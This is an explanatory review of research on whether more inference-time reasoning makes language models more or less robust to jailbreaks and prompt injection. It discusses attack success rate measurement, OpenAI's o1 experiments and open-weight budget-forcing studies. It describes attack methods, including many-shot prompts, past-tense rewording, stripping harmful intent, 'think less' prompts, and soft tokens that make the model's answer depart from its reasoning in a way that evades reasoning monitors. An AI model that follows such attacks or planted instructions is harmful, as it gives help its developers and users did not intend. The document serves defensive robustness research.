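# Whether more inference-time reasoning helps jailbreak attackers or defenders

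## Jailbreaks, reasoning models and how the contest is measured

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the person or model that writes the jailbreak, and the target is the model that receives it. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to override those of its user or operator.

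Many current models are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A target model can use that reasoning to work out the real purpose of a request. An attacker can use a reasoning model to plan a jailbreak, score the result and try again. Experiments are needed to determine which side gains more, and their results are easy to misread without some definitions and a little arithmetic.

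### Why safety training leaves room for a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of successful jailbreaks. One is "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for being safe, and an attacker can write a request that puts these aims in conflict, for instance by setting harmless-looking conditions on the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. Once the model has begun to comply, the most plausible continuation is more compliance.

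The other cause is "mismatched generalization". The pretraining corpus is far larger and more varied than the safety training material, so a model learns abilities that safety training does not cover. For example, it may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. *Jailbroken* concludes that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger will not be enough to close the gap.

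*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on this account, hypothesizing that jailbreak techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. The account itself remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one and adds that the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood.

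If the account is roughly right, longer reasoning could help both defenders and attackers. A model that works out in writing what an encoded request means has a second chance to refuse it, but the same work also makes the model better at carrying it out.

### Thinking, and the controls on it

A reasoning model first writes its thinking, then writes an answer with both the request and the thinking as input. According to OpenAI, the thinking can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It is a form of inference-time compute, which is computation used to run a model rather than train it.

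OpenAI's API does not return this text, and Anthropic hides it on Claude 5 and later models unless the user asks for a summary. This matters because an attacker who can read the target's reasoning may learn why an attempt failed.

Developers offer two main controls over the length of a model's reasoning. One is a thinking budget, a limit or target for the number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes its budget as a target, and the model may stop well short of it. The other is an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's newer models reject a fixed budget and take an effort level instead.

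Switching thinking off has become harder. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the "none" setting, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models on which thinking is always on. Even when thinking is on, no effort level guarantees that the model will think on every request, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

The setting is therefore a poor measure of how much a target reasons. A target at "high" may think for thousands of tokens about a mathematics problem and hardly at all about a harmful request that it refuses at once. The names of the levels also differ between companies. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, has to map one list of levels onto what each developer's interface accepts. A sound experiment thus records how many tokens of thinking the target wrote. Comparing thinking on with thinking off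 requires a model that allows both. Experimenters have the most freedom with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because they can also cut the model's thinking short or make it continue.

### Three changes under one name

"More inference-time compute" can describe three quite different changes to the contest:

1. The target thinks longer before it answers.
2. The attacker thinks longer before each attempt.
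3. The attacker makes more attempts, with no extra thought behind any of them.

If an experimenter lengthens the target model's thinking and replays a list of old jailbreaks, a fall in successes shows that longer thinking helps against that list. It does not show what a reasoning attacker could do with the same extra computation. An attacking model that reads each refusal, reasons about it and rewrites its request is using both more thinking and more tries. Its results cannot show which of the two caused its successes unless another attacker gets the same number of tries without the reasoning.

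*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measures how attack success varies with the target's inference-time compute and, separately, with the attacker's resources. But the measure of resources differs across attacks. It is prompt length in one, number of queries in another and optimisation steps in a third.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attack uses the target's weights or internal values, for instance to calculate which change to a prompt would make a compliant answer more likely. A black-box attack uses only the target's replies. The distinction isn't strict, because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one.

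Tests also differ in whether the attack is static, using prompts written in advance, or adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts it to the particular model or defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can badly overestimate how robust a defence is. A low success rate for last year's prompts is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has studied it.

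### What a success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated judge and number of tries. The judge is the model or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. With n requests and up to k tries at each,

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one answer the judge calls harmful) / n.

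Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If an attacker fails 99 times on a request and succeeds once, that request counts as a success.

A model that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is a perfect 0%. Any claim that longer thinking makes a model safer therefore also needs a figure for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

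### The judge is part of the result

Judges range from searches for refusal phrases to classifiers, language models with written scoring instructions, and human readers, and the choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate a request into a little-used language. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one target, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

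A language model judges answers better than a phrase search does, but it still makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance, partly because attacks produce distorted answers unlike those on which developers had validated the judges. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leans towards hard cases. Zaremba and colleagues note that human evaluators also often disagree about whether an answer gives real help with a misdeed or only general information.

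Using the same judge throughout does not fully solve the problem. Let α be the true success rate, let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and let FPR be the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For one try per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system measures 60% and the other 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. With reasoning models, if answers after long thinking differ in length or style from answers without it, the judge's errors may also differ, and part of an apparent gain in safety could come from the judge. Researchers can address this by checking the judge against human labels separately for each condition.

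### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over 100. Success rates of 1% and 63% may therefore describe the same attack on the same model.

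The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a defence slows an attacker. If longer thinking halves p to 0.5%, the rate at 100 tries drops from 63% to about 39%, and the attacker needs 200 tries to get back to 63%. While p is small, dividing it by some factor means the attacker needs about that many times more tries. This helps the defender a good deal if each try takes a lot of time or money, but very little if tries are almost free.

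Judges' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers at random, an attack allowed 100 tries would appear to succeed about 63% of the time, even against a target that never gave a harmful answer.

Some published comparisons give the methods different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze one in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the other on a single answer. Even a 1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures cannot show which method is stronger. A fairer test gives both methods the same number of tries and adds a baseline that repeats the unaltered request the same number of times.

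The rule for combining tries has to match as well. Most authors count a request as broken if any try succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability, so it counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds. If each of ten independent tries has a 90% chance of success, the chance that a request counts as broken is almost 100% under the first rule and about 35% under the second.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which can make later tries better. But a fixed prompt sent to a target with no randomness in its output may get the same refusal a hundred times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this repetition by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries.

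Requests also differ in difficulty, which affects how the attack success rate grows with more tries. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on every request, while another always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have a 1% attack success rate on a single try. After 100 independent tries per request, the rate is 63% for the first model and still 1% for the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such differences by fitting a distribution to the success probabilities of individual requests, and shows that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as tries increase. In its tests, one attack was behind on the first try and ahead by the fifteenth. A single-try rate is therefore no substitute for the rate at 100 tries, and experimenters with enough resources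 should report the success rate across the full range of tries.

Attacks given the same number of tries can still use different amounts of computation. One try may be a single query, or it may involve a second model that writes the prompt or many trial calculations on the target's weights. Counting tries is suitable for comparing how often attacks succeed, but comparing the effort of attackers and defenders requires measuring the computation each side uses.

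Experiments that follow these rules can answer the question. Each uses a fixed set of harmful requests, a judge that people have checked under each condition, and an attacker with stated access. Researchers lengthen the target's reasoning and record how much it actually writes. They then measure how far the attack success rate falls, at one try and at many; how much more reasoning, or how many more tries, an adaptive attacker needs to bring it back up; and how many more harmless requests the target refuses.

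## OpenAI's 2025 test of longer thinking against stronger attacks

In January 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which Zaremba and colleagues attacked two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, while varying both how much the target thought and what resources the attacker had. On many tasks, attacks that succeeded when the target thought briefly almost always failed when it thought for longer. Results were mixed on requests for harmful information, the usual aim of a jailbreak.

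OpenAI shut down o1-preview in July 2025 and o1-mini that October, according to its *Deprecations* page. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the tests on those models, though some have tried the same idea on open-weight models.

### The design

The experimenters lengthened the target's thinking by requesting more reasoning effort, as they would for a hard mathematics problem. They did no adversarial training (training on examples of the attacks) for these tasks. They added a prompt warning the model of possible attacks only in the image tests.

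They held back because adversarial training prepares a model for attacks that its developer has thought of, and attackers then find others. If thinking alone made a model harder to fool, it might also work against attacks that nobody had foreseen. OpenAI still uses adversarial training, though. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker and reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

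The attacker's resources took four main forms:

- **Length of prompt.** A "many-shot" attack fills the prompt with examples in which the attacker gets the desired answer, in the hope that the target will continue the pattern. The attacker writes it in advance, and a longer prompt holds more examples.
- **Number of attempts.** A smaller reasoning model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target behaved, reasons about the failure and tries again. It stops at its first success or after 25 attempts. This attack is black-box and adaptive.
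- **Optimisation steps.** A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. In a "soft token" attack, the attacker sets those numbers directly and adjusts them step by step to make the desired answer more likely. This requires white-box access, which OpenAI's customers do not have.
- **Number of injections.** The attacker plants more copies of an instruction in a web page.

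Most of the results are grids showing the attack success rate at different levels of the target's inference-time compute and the attacker's resources. They show whether the success rate rises or falls as either increases, but not how much extra compute the target needs to offset a stronger attack. Where the paper lists the requested levels of thinking, it numbers them from 1 to 5 and gives no token counts.

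### Arithmetic with an attacker's message inside

Much of the experiment used mathematics problems rather than harmful requests. The target received a problem and an instruction to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers except the closing one. The problems were additions, multiplications and items from MATH, a collection of competition problems. (The paper's main text and worked examples have two-digit numbers in the additions and multiplications, while its captions mention four digits.) In each attack, the attacker tried to make the target answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

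Arithmetic errors aren't dangerous in themselves, but the task makes attacks easy to score. The rule is explicit and each problem has one right answer. An attack succeeds only if the model gives the number the attacker chose, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

With the many-shot attack, Zaremba and colleagues found the same broad pattern across all nine combinations of three problem types and three aims. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length the success rate tended to zero as the target's compute grew. The plots for the attacking model, which had 25 attempts, were broadly similar. A published sample of the target's reasoning suggests how more compute helps it resist. The reasoning mentions that the examples all led to 42 and raises the option of following them, then returns to the instruction to ignore that part of the text and does the multiplication.

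Attack success sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the target to give seven times the correct answer, attacks failed against a target that did very little thinking, succeeded more often as thinking increased, and then declined. The researchers' explanation is that the target has to solve the problem and then multiply the answer, so the attack fails if the target can barely solve the problem. The same could happen with an encoded jailbreak if the target needs less thinking to decode it than to recognise the harm.

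Soft tokens were much harder to resist. With several of them and no restriction on their values, the attack soon succeeded nearly every time. The optimisation pushed those values to more than 1,000 times the normal size, so the experimenters also tested soft tokens capped at the size of ordinary tokens. More thinking helped the target on almost all the tasks, but attacks with enough capped soft tokens still worked well at the levels of thinking tested. The target was most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's aim was simple.

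In one transcript from the uncapped attack, the target correctly solved a MATH problem, reaching 259, wrote that it should ignore the marked text, repeated that the answer was 259, and then answered 42. The experimenters had optimised the soft token to produce this result by maximising the probability of the target's own normal reasoning followed by the attacker's answer. Thinking can protect a model only if the answer follows from the thinking, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can break that connection. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have detected nothing wrong until the last line.

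### Clear rules and planted instructions

Rule following is closer to a real safety problem than arithmetic is. OpenAI tested whether attackers could get the target models to break unambiguous rules from its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Here the attacker could write any text, rather than being confined to a marked part of the prompt. The experimenters used the many-shot attack and the attacking model, and they told the attacking model which rule to make the target break. As with arithmetic, attacks succeeded less often as the target used more compute.

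The web-page test adapted SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that are hard to answer from memory but easy with the right page. The target received a question and a page containing the answer. The experimenters added instructions to the page to output a fixed word instead, and left the rest of the page unchanged. A neural network graded the answers by checking whether that word appeared, and it agreed with human graders every time. In most settings, more thinking reduced the attack success rate to zero.

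In a more complicated version, the target read a series of web results, the last of which contained the attack. The attack's success rate again approached zero once compute passed a threshold. Raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference. The authors suggest that other messages between the last web result and the final answer may have weakened the instructions' effect.

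These are good results against a crude attacker. Planting an instruction 256 times makes the attack larger without making it more sophisticated. The experimenters did not use the attacking model on the web pages, where it might have used its attempts to learn which instructions the target obeyed.

### Images

For the image tests, the experimenters asked o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, to name what each picture showed. A wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The main image set, Attack-Bard, consists of pictures with small pixel changes that its creators optimised to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Many of these changes also fool other models. Because the images were fixed in advance, the attack was static and the attacker's resources did not vary.

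Longer thinking helped, but much less than it did with text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, estimated from the plot that the attack success rate fell only from 46% at the start to 39% at the maximum compute shown. Even this gain may have little to do with attacks, since a model that gets better at recognising pictures in general will also recognise a few more of the altered ones. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, within a range of roughly 88% to 93%, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, within a range of about 72% to 80%.

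McDonald and colleagues suggest that the result was weak because thinking cannot correct an image the model has already misperceived. They had several vision models describe attacked pictures, then gave the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a text-reasoning model from Anthropic, to classify. One vision model described a water bird as a person swimming, and more thinking by Claude did not improve its accuracy on that model's descriptions. With descriptions from a vision model that had extensive adversarial training, Claude at low effort did better than o1-v at maximum effort.

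The image test also differs from the rest of the design because Zaremba and colleagues used prompts that directed o1-v's attention to robustness. McDonald and colleagues point out that the paper does not specify them, so part of the result may depend on wording that other researchers cannot check.

### Misuse prompts and unclear rules

The most relevant tests for jailbreaks used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, with a grader for the answers. Whether longer thinking helped depended heavily on the attack.

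In the first test, the experimenters combined 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the least safe tenth of the answers. This is a demanding measure, roughly simulating an attacker who already knows which few jailbreaks work best on each request. Safety by this measure rose almost continuously with compute. However, the test was static because every jailbreak came from an existing collection.

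The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original misuse prompts. The authors then rewrote the requests in the past tense, because earlier research had found that models are less likely to refuse questions about how people used to do something than questions about how to do it now. The attack then succeeded up to 25% of the time, and longer thinking did not seem to help. But when the authors read the answers, they found that many cases were unclear. For example, the grader had marked an answer about academic plagiarism as harmful, but the authors saw nothing illegal in it.

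The attacking model did even better. Its task was to obtain information relevant to a harmful request, using any wording. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of the target's compute, and Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that thinking helped the target resist. The attacker often began by removing the harmful intention from the request and asking about the same subject in an innocent context. Much of that knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses, and OpenAI's policy may well allow a model to provide it.

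The paper therefore attributes this to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, not a failure of the target. The grader compared the target's answer with the original harmful request, which the target never saw. The target checked the request it did see against its rules and may have applied them correctly, in which case longer thinking had no error to correct.

This explanation is plausible, and their example supports it, but they did not measure how many of the successes it explains. They could have asked experts to sort the answers into those that broke the policy and those that the policy permitted. Without that, some of the disputed cases could be real failures of robustness. The distinction matters less outside the company, because useful help with a crime is equally useful to the attacker whether the target misapplied its policy or the policy had a gap. But if removing the intention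 also removed the dangerous detail, the attack success rate overstates the harm, and the benchmark cannot separate these cases from those where the attacker got useful help.

### Forty people try to break o1-preview

A further test replaced the automated grader with expert human judges. Forty people attacked o1-preview in four areas: erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm. The experimenters requested five levels of thinking, hid the level from the attackers, randomised the order and moved people between batches. The attackers searched at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The experimenters then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

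| Requested level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Longer thinking slowed the human attackers, who needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. That corresponds to a success rate of about 4.4% per attempt instead of 9.1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 of them would still succeed at least once about 68% of the time at the highest level, compared with 91% at the lowest.

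The figures are also less precise than they look. Each average rests on only 20 successes. If attempts were independent, the average at level 2 would have a standard error of about 3.6 attempts, which is too large to rank the three middle levels. The averages at the lowest and highest levels differ by a little over two standard errors. For the transferred prompts, each difference between the top three levels is about one prompt in 80.

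The fall from 36% to 19% in the transfer test may exaggerate the benefit of thinking, because each level faced a different set of 80 prompts. The lowest level faced prompts that had beaten targets with more thinking, and the highest faced prompts that had beaten targets with less. If beating a longer-thinking target takes a stronger prompt, the lowest level had the harder test.

Even so, these figures are the paper's most relevant evidence on jailbreaks, because the attackers were people who adapted their attacks, the requests concerned real safety policies, experts judged the answers, and the experimenters set the level of thinking. More thinking produced a gain of about a factor of two.

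### Four conditions, and the law and the judge

Why should thinking work so well on sums and so poorly on misuse prompts? Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to behave safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data, and tell which instructions have priority.
2. Rules exist that say what it should and should not do, and how to resolve conflicts.
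3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to the case at hand, including strange cases unlike those in its training.

The OpenAI researchers claim that longer thinking helps only with applying the rules, and they do not claim to have solved even that. The arithmetic task is designed so that the model only has to apply a rule. Markers divide the input, the attacker cannot write the closing marker, and the prompt states the rule.

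Real prompt injection is harder. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented on the day of publication that the first condition describes the central unsolved problem. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of tokens, so an attacker can make text in that material look like instructions. If the model mistakes the attacker's text for its user's, it may use longer reasoning to work out how best to follow it.

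For the misuse prompts, the models had learned the rules in training, through a method described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The company gave a reasoning model its safety rules along with a request and collected answers whose thinking referred to the rules. It then removed the rules from the prompt, trained the model to produce the same thinking without them, and improved the result with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. So although the 2025 experiment used no adversarial training, the o-series models did have relevant training, because they had learned to consult safety rules as they thought. A reasoning model trained only to solve mathematics problems might use the extra time quite differently.

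Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge. They tested whether more time makes a better judge, not how to write good laws. A judge with more time makes fewer mistakes when the law is clear, as in the arithmetic tasks, but will still let the defendant go when the law does not cover the case.

The comparison is useful, but it understates what a judge does. Human judges spend much of their time on unclear cases, and part of their work is deciding whether an innocent-looking question has a harmful purpose. In the tests with the attacking model, there was little sign that more thinking time helped the defending model recognize harmful requests that had been rewritten, though one might have hoped it would.

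The paper also argues that more thinking, unlike many defences, improves a model's ordinary performance, but it doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests at each level of thinking. OpenAI's report on deliberative alignment says that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while avoiding unnecessary refusals, but it compares different models rather than different amounts of thinking by the same model.

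### Making the target think less, or think badly

If thinking protects a model, an attacker has a reason to interfere with it. Zaremba and colleagues identify two ways to do so.

The researchers call the first attack "think less". The attacker adds text that leads the target to cut its thinking short to another attack that works best when the target thinks little. The researchers got their version of this text from human attackers and added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples, which was enough to beat the targets when they thought very little. It worked well on o1-mini, which thought considerably less. On some tasks the combined attack beat the ordinary many-shot attack by more than 25 percentage points. o1-preview was much more resistant, though the researchers acknowledge that another prompt might have worked on it.

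Because of this weakness, a model may think only briefly even when the developer has set it to think for a long time. But the developer can see how much the model thought and flag answers that took suspiciously little thinking. Most of the other attacks in the paper did not noticeably shorten the target's thinking, and some lengthened it.

The opposite weakness is "nerd sniping", in which the target thinks at length but unproductively, going round in loops or working on something unrelated to its rules. The name comes from an xkcd comic about distracting clever people with irresistible problems. The attacking model sometimes found such distractions by itself. The researchers looked for the effect by comparing answers within each requested level of thinking. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in cases with a typical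 amount.

Increasing the average thinking time helps the model resist attacks, but unusually long thinking on an individual response is a bad sign. A difficult or confusing attack may both prolong the thinking and cause the failure. The extra thinking may instead cause the failure itself, by leading the model away from its instructions. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and Zaremba and colleagues present nerd sniping as a possible strategy, not as an attack they had developed and tested. Either way, developers can watch for thinking that is far too long as well as far too short.

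### Was the thinking set or only observed?

The same question applies to the paper's main result. To show that thinking causes robustness, the experimenters should set the amount of thinking and compare the outcomes. If they only group the answers by how much the target happened to think, something else may explain the pattern.

The paper arranges the results of the tests with human attackers and the "think less" plots by the level that the experimenters requested, but it arranges most of the grids by the compute that the target actually used. The grey areas in those grids show this, because they mark amounts of compute with too few samples. These gaps would not exist if the experimenters had assigned each amount themselves.

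Sorting attempts by how much thinking the target model actually did can mislead in either direction. If an attacker instructs the model to answer 42, a model that complies doesn't need to solve the problem, so it may stop thinking early. Successful attacks would then be associated with short thinking even if short thinking didn't make the model more vulnerable. If the attacker instead wants the correct answer multiplied by seven, complying takes extra work, so successful attacks could be associated with longer thinking.

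The plots for the attacking model are also hard to interpret because they show the target's compute over a whole run, which ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. The captions don't make clear whether this is the total or the average per attempt. If it is the total, success would appear to fall as thinking increased, even if thinking had no effect. For example, if a target thought for the same time on every attempt, a run that succeeded at once would contain one attempt's worth of thinking, while a run that never succeeded would contain 25, so all the failures would sit at the high end of the scale. Averaging over attempts would avoid this particular problem.

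These limitations don't make the main finding false. The experimenters requested different amounts of thinking, so their settings probably account for much of the variation in the grids. The human test, with its random order and hidden levels, directly supports a causal effect of requesting more effort, which is also what a developer can control. But the causal evidence is stronger for the modest slowing of human attackers than for the steep falls towards zero in the grids. McDonald and colleagues, who build on the paper, describe its finding as a correlation. They also note that thinking can add risks when outsiders can read it, though o1's was hidden.

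OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still lists reasoning among the things that help its models resist attempts to get round their rules, but its table of known prompt injections does not break the scores down by reasoning effort. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the effort and showed that its effect can be small. They trained a small attacking model against a series of increasingly robust targets, then tried it on GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, at three levels of effort. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, plants instructions in material that a model reads while carrying out tasks for a user.

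| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning again lowered the attack success rate, as in the 2025 result, but going from low to high effort cut the rate per attempt by less than a tenth. The comparison with o1 is loose because the models, tasks and attackers differ, and "low" effort on a 2026 model may already include most of the thinking that helps. The 2025 web pages repeated the same kind of instruction, while the attacker that Yin and colleagues used had learned from thousands of earlier attempts which instructions such targets will obey.

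## Longer thinking in open-weight models, hidden and visible

OpenAI's test of o1-preview and o1-mini gave no token counts, and nobody outside the company could read the models' thinking. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models, whose token counts and thinking are visible. Longer thinking helped against two kinds of attack and made little difference to a third when they judged only the final answer, but it made the results worse for all three when they judged the thinking instead.

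The models came from DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi families, and two of them, called STAR-1, had extra safety training. All are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. (The paper's text puts the smallest at 7 billion, its list of models at 8 billion.)

### How to enforce a thinking budget

Wu and colleagues controlled the length of the thinking with budget forcing, a method from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A reasoning model normally ends its thinking by writing a marker. When the model reaches the limit, the experimenter's software inserts this marker and a cue for the final answer, so the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. If the model is about to stop early, the software withholds the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues thinking, often by checking what it has just written.

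Muennighoff and colleagues developed this method for mathematics. Making their own model reason past its natural stopping point raised its score on 30 competition problems from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gain flattened out by the sixth extension, and too many extensions can send a model into repetitive loops.

The budgets in the robustness tests ran from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Because the experimenters set the length themselves, differences between budgets are effects of the budget, which was less certain for most of OpenAI's grids. But those effects may not come from *extra* thinking. Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separately tested the two parts of budget forcing, cutting thinking off and adding "Wait", on mathematics problems. Wu found that the curves rose mostly because low limits cut models off before they had finished.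 Adding "Wait" gave unsteady results. One model improved with the fourth addition and got worse with the fifth, because it kept switching between two answers.

A model limited to 100 tokens of thinking, about a short paragraph, may stop before it considers the rules it is supposed to follow. A large safety gain between 100 and 16,000 tokens could therefore mean mainly that very short thinking is dangerous. A developer deciding whether to allow more thinking needs to know what happens when the model thinks for longer than it would have on its own.

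### Counting only the answer

There were three main tasks, all with attacks or requests written in advance:

- **Prompt injection.** The model received a task and some data, with an unrelated and harmless question planted in the data. It failed if it answered the planted question. There were 500 such prompts, from a dataset called SEP.
- **Prompt extraction.** The model's instructions contained a secret password, and a user's message tried to get it out. The model failed if it revealed the exact password. The 570 cases came from Tensor Trust, an online game.
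- **Harmful requests.** The model received 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of misuse, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it refused.

The paper reports robustness, the share of cases in which the model did not fail. As the reasoning budget increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the robustness of QwQ-32B, one of the Qwen models, rose from about 35% to 75% on prompt injection and from about 60% to 80% on extraction. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B refusing around 70% of them at every budget.

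For the two tasks that improved, injection and extraction, Wu and colleagues wrote explicit rules into the prompt, telling the model which part of the input held its instructions and what to keep secret. They added nothing to the prompt for harmful requests. They credit the gains mainly to these rules, which a model with more tokens has more room to recognise and apply. That fits OpenAI's claim that longer thinking helps a model apply rules it already knows. But they report no runs of these two tasks that vary the token budget without the rules, so it is unclear how much longer thinking would help on its own.

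In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested injections against AI agents that work through a command line. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of cases where attacks usually did well. By contrast, *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on thinking in Qwen-Flash raised the success of injections in nearly all the tool-using scenarios tested.

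The flat result on harmful requests is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it looks, because the models received the requests without any jailbreak. It shows that more thinking time rarely changed whether these models complied with a plain request, but not whether more time would help them recognize a disguised one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, and that more thinking does not resolve the ambiguity. *RAPO* (2026) points to another possible reason: what the model thinks about. On one set of attacks, safety took up 27.9% of the thinking when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak worked. The safety share also shrank as attacks became more complex. A larger thinking budget might therefore go mostly to the attacker's task. But the correlation could also arise because a model that is going to refuse will naturally spend some of its thinking on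 why.

### Counting the thinking

For their second set of results, Wu and colleagues ignored the answer and checked whether the thinking contained forbidden material. R1-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1, was about 90% robust to prompt injection with 100 tokens of thinking and under 20% robust with 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. They call this decline an "inverse scaling law".

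They also give an argument for expecting it. Call a token malicious if it belongs to something the model should not write, such as a secret password. Suppose that each token of thinking has a chance of at least p of being malicious, whatever came before it. The chance that at least one malicious token appears in L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

This is the formula for repeated tries, with tokens in place of tries. If p is 0.0001, the chance is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

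### How much of the fall holds by construction

The direction of this result needs no experiment. The first 100 tokens of a long text are still there when it reaches 16,000, so a password that appears early counts against the model at every longer budget, and a model that has avoided it so far still has time to slip. A count of texts containing at least one bad token can rise with length, but apart from random variation between runs it cannot fall. (Harmful requests are a partial exception, because a judge reading the whole text might overlook an early lapse.)

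The experiment does show that the effect is large. A model that never wrote the password in its thinking would have stayed at 100% however long it thought, and these models were far below that.

The assumption of a constant risk per token is harder to defend. R1-Qwen-14B was about 90% robust after 100 tokens. At a constant risk, it would be 81% robust after 200 tokens, about 1% after 4,400 and practically zero long before 16,000. The reported figure of "under 20%" at 16,000 tokens is a steep fall, but presumably not to zero. The risk is more likely concentrated in certain places, such as where the model restates what it has been given, and close to zero elsewhere. The conference abstract of *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* describes the law as "theoretically motivated", while the full paper says "intuitively motivated", which is more accurate.

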